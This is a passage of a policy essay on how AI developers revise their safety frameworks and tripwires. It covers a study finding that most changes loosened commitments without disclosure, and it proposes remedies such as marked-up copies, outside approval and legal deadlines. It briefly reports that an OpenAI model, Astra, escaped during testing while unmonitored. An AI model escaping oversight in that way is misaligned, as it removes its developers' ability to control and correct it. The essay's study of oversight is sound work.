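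An exception of this kind would be safer if an outsider had to confirm the facts about the rival, and if it expired after, say, three months. The rival might fix its safeguards in that time, and if it didn't, the company would have to make its case again.

### The case against acting alone

Developers defend such exceptions by arguing that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI. He says a careful company at the front can show that safer practices are possible and attract staff who care about them, and other companies then copy the practices to compete. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the leading company, though he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

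Suppose, for illustration, that three developers each have a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a more careful one has a 1 per cent chance. The combined chance of a catastrophe is about 9.6 per cent. If the careful developer stops, it falls to about 8.7 per cent, as long as the others' chances stay the same. Stopping makes the total worse only if losing the careful developer's influence raises each of the others' chances above about 3.3 per cent.

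The argument needs only a small influence to be right, but nobody has measured that influence, so it could just as easily be wrong. A company's leaders will also find the argument very tempting to believe, because it implies that the world needs their company to keep going.

Amodei adds that if Anthropic came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". This is a tripwire without a trigger condition, because he doesn't say what would lead the company to believe that. A developer that relies on its influence over rivals could make its claim of influence testable by naming three safety practices it expects them to adopt within a year and saying what it will do if they adopt none.

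A company may have good reasons not to pause alone, but they don't justify denying that its model has crossed a line. If it declares the crossing and explains why it is continuing, governments and rivals learn that the danger has arrived and can consider acting together.

### 710 commitments traced through revisions

A company that doesn't want to declare a crossing or use an exception can change the framework. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how often companies loosen their commitments and whether they tell readers. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with each company's own account of its changes. The collection contains 43 framework versions and nine companion documents.

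Zhu then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers, which contained 710 commitments in all, including new ones. He recorded whether each commitment had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document, or been added. A change counted as material if it altered one of these:

- what the commitment covered
- the threshold or trigger
- who had to act
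- how strong the obligation was
- what the company would disclose
- what followed from a result

About 480 of the 710 were material changes. They included 306 changes to existing commitments, of which 230 (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share ranged from 67 to 78 per cent when Zhu left out each company in turn, so no single company explains the pattern.

That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If they are included, just under half of all material changes loosened something. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it had become stronger in one way and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the original figure falls from 75 to 70 per cent. Companies were adding promises while loosening old ones, but a new promise about publishing reports doesn't replace a threshold that somebody was relying on.

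Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. For 64 per cent of the material changes in those pairs (95 per cent confidence interval: 59 to 69), the account did not disclose that the commitment had changed in the direction it did. In about half of these cases, the account at least mentioned the kind of commitment involved. In the rest, which made up 30 per cent of all material changes in the eight pairs, it gave no hint of the change. The remaining four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account.

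Companies failed to identify 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. The gap nearly disappears if vague mentions count as disclosure, so companies mainly described weakenings more vaguely rather than omitting them more often. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. One innocent explanation is that people who write a summary of changes may be more excited about what they have added.

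Some of the unannounced changes affect tripwires directly. OpenAI's 2025 revision added a footnote saying that fine-tuned or distilled versions of a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safeguards. But further training can bring out abilities that the original tests missed. Another change replaced a promise that a safety case "will be updated" after red-teaming with a statement that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". A finding that undermines the safety case therefore no longer requires anyone to revise it.

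Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research used to refer to a model "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The company later changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The 2x figure was only an example, but evaluators could compare their measurements with it. Losing the dates may matter even more, because the baseline can now rise as progress speeds up.

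The main limitation of Zhu's study is that no other person checked his coding. One of Anthropic's Claude models made the first pass, and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases using rules he had written. The independent checks were also done by Claude models. Agreement was high on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but lower on whether a company had announced them. On that question, the models' agreement with Zhu was 0.59 and 0.60 on a standard measure, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions.

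The checks would move the main result by only a few points. On one sample, the share of changes that readers couldn't identify was 58 per cent under Zhu's coding, and 52 and 55 per cent under the two other models' coding. The choice of unit makes a larger difference. The overall figure falls from 64 to 49 per cent if Zhu groups all the changes in a section and counts the section as announced when the company identified any of them. Both figures weight every material change equally, so a company could explain its biggest change clearly and still score poorly.

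### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic did roughly that in February 2026, when it replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0. It openly said it was dropping its commitments to pause alone because doing so would let the least careful developers set the pace.

The revision made 86 material changes. Zhu found that 56 of the 60 changes to existing commitments loosened them. The company's account ran to about 14,000 words, but readers couldn't tell from it that 58 of the changes had happened, or in which direction. One unmentioned change removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. That promise had provided useful early warning by making the company write down dangers for which it had not yet set a threshold.

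Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, which no other company in the study has done. But it didn't publish one for this revision, its largest.

The weaker response in version 3.0 may have made Anthropic more willing to declare the threshold crossed. Under a promise to pause, the company could have lost its market position by declaring a crossing, so its managers would have had strong reasons to find the evidence insufficient. With the milder response in place, it declared the research threshold met nine months later. This is only one case, and METR's investigation probably mattered too. But a promise of security work and public reports can protect people better than a promise to pause if the company would declare a crossing under the first but never under the second.

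### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework on 18 August 2026, after the warning about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face. Constantin reports that the company says most of the document dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped during testing because it had underestimated what the model could do.

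This is a good reason to revise a safety policy. But OpenAI announced the rewrite 11 days after saying it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and 14 days before confirming that it had. OpenAI could have published a higher threshold and found Astra below it. Instead, it applied the old threshold and declared that Astra met it. The rewrite is unfinished, so nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the next version will be stricter.

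### When a revision is a rescue

Lakatos asked whether a changed theory rules out more than the old one, and the same question applies to a revised trigger condition. Outsiders can apply the old and new versions to the same evidence. If a model meets the old condition but not the new one, the revision may have let the company avoid setting off its own tripwire.

If changing a tripwire's condition reverses the verdict on a model, that doesn't prove the company changed it to spare the model, because the old condition may have been wrong. For example, a test of biology knowledge might turn out to measure how well a model remembers textbooks, so a high score would show little about danger. The company should then be able to point to evidence about the test that would convince someone who didn't know which model benefited from the change. It should also replace the test with one that would probably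 catch a dangerous model.

Google DeepMind's change from "2x" to "substantially" does badly by this standard. The new wording is vaguer, not "sharpened," and makes it harder for outsiders to declare the condition met. There is no sign, however, that the company made the change to protect a particular model. Anthropic's version 3.0 is a mixed case. It weakened the response to a threshold that the company later declared met, but the company published its reasons before the crossing, so critics could challenge them on their merits.

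The person who decides whether a revision is justified has the same conflict of interest as the person who declares a crossing. Rules for revision therefore need to work without anyone having to prove bad faith.

### Making changes visible

The easiest improvement is to publish a marked-up copy with every revision. Zhu checked one of Anthropic's marked-up copies in full and found that it showed all five material changes, two of which were unclear or missing in the company's written summaries. Longer explanations are a poor substitute, because across the eight revisions that came with an explanation, its length had little relation to how many changes readers could identify.

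Readers of a marked-up copy can still miss an important change among hundreds of punctuation corrections. Zhu therefore proposes that companies list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Readers can then find the changes easily in the list and use the marked-up copy to check that the list is complete.

Readers also need the old versions. Anthropic's separate compliance framework lists its changes across four versions in detail, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so nobody can check the list. Zhu also found nine cases, two of them involving material changes, where companies had replaced a file with a changed text under the same address or version number. An outside archive of every version would solve both problems cheaply.

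### No loosening while a test is pending

A company can move a threshold just before its model crosses it, even if the change is visible. A simple rule would forbid changing a threshold while a model is being tested against it. But a company that releases a model every two months is nearly always testing something, so it might never be able to revise its framework.

Judging each model by the version in force when its training began would be more practical. A looser version would apply only to models whose training starts later, while a stricter one could take effect at once. For the first model under a new version, the company would publish the result under both the old and new versions. OpenAI came close to this with Astra, though no rule required it.

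Sometimes the old condition will be clearly mistaken, and the company will have to declare a crossing it considers harmless. It can publish its reasons in the same announcement. It then has to persuade people that the safeguards are unnecessary, which is much better than quietly deciding that the condition never applied.

### Consent from outside

A stronger remedy would require an outside body to approve any change that loosens a threshold or the response to crossing it. That body could be an embedded evaluator, a regulator, or a trust with its own technical advisers. The company could still tighten its rules without approval.

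A company that needs another body's consent to loosen a threshold has a reason to write it vaguely or set it very high from the start. To weaken that incentive, the body should have to answer requests within a fixed time, such as 30 days. Giving the body a say in the original wording would also help.

A body that approves changes to a tripwire needs to see test results, or it can't tell whether a model is about to cross the existing line. It would need access like METR's in autumn 2026, and the right to publish any refusal.

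### What the law requires

The law already regulates framework revisions to some extent. If a large developer makes a material change to its framework, SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least once a year. They must record how and why each update changed the framework, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

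Zhu argues that a general explanation can satisfy both rules without identifying the individual changes. Readers couldn't identify 60 per cent of the material changes in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and 67 per cent in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference, but there was no sign of improvement.

The timing is also a weakness, because a company that justifies a change 30 days after making it may already have released the model that benefited from the change. Legislators could require companies to publish any loosening 30 days before it takes effect, with a list of the material changes. Evaluators would then have time to check whether a model in testing would meet the old condition but not the new one.

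The AI Office can start checking without a new law. It receives every update from the companies that signed the Code, so it can compare each version with the last and publish any changes that the company left out of its own account.
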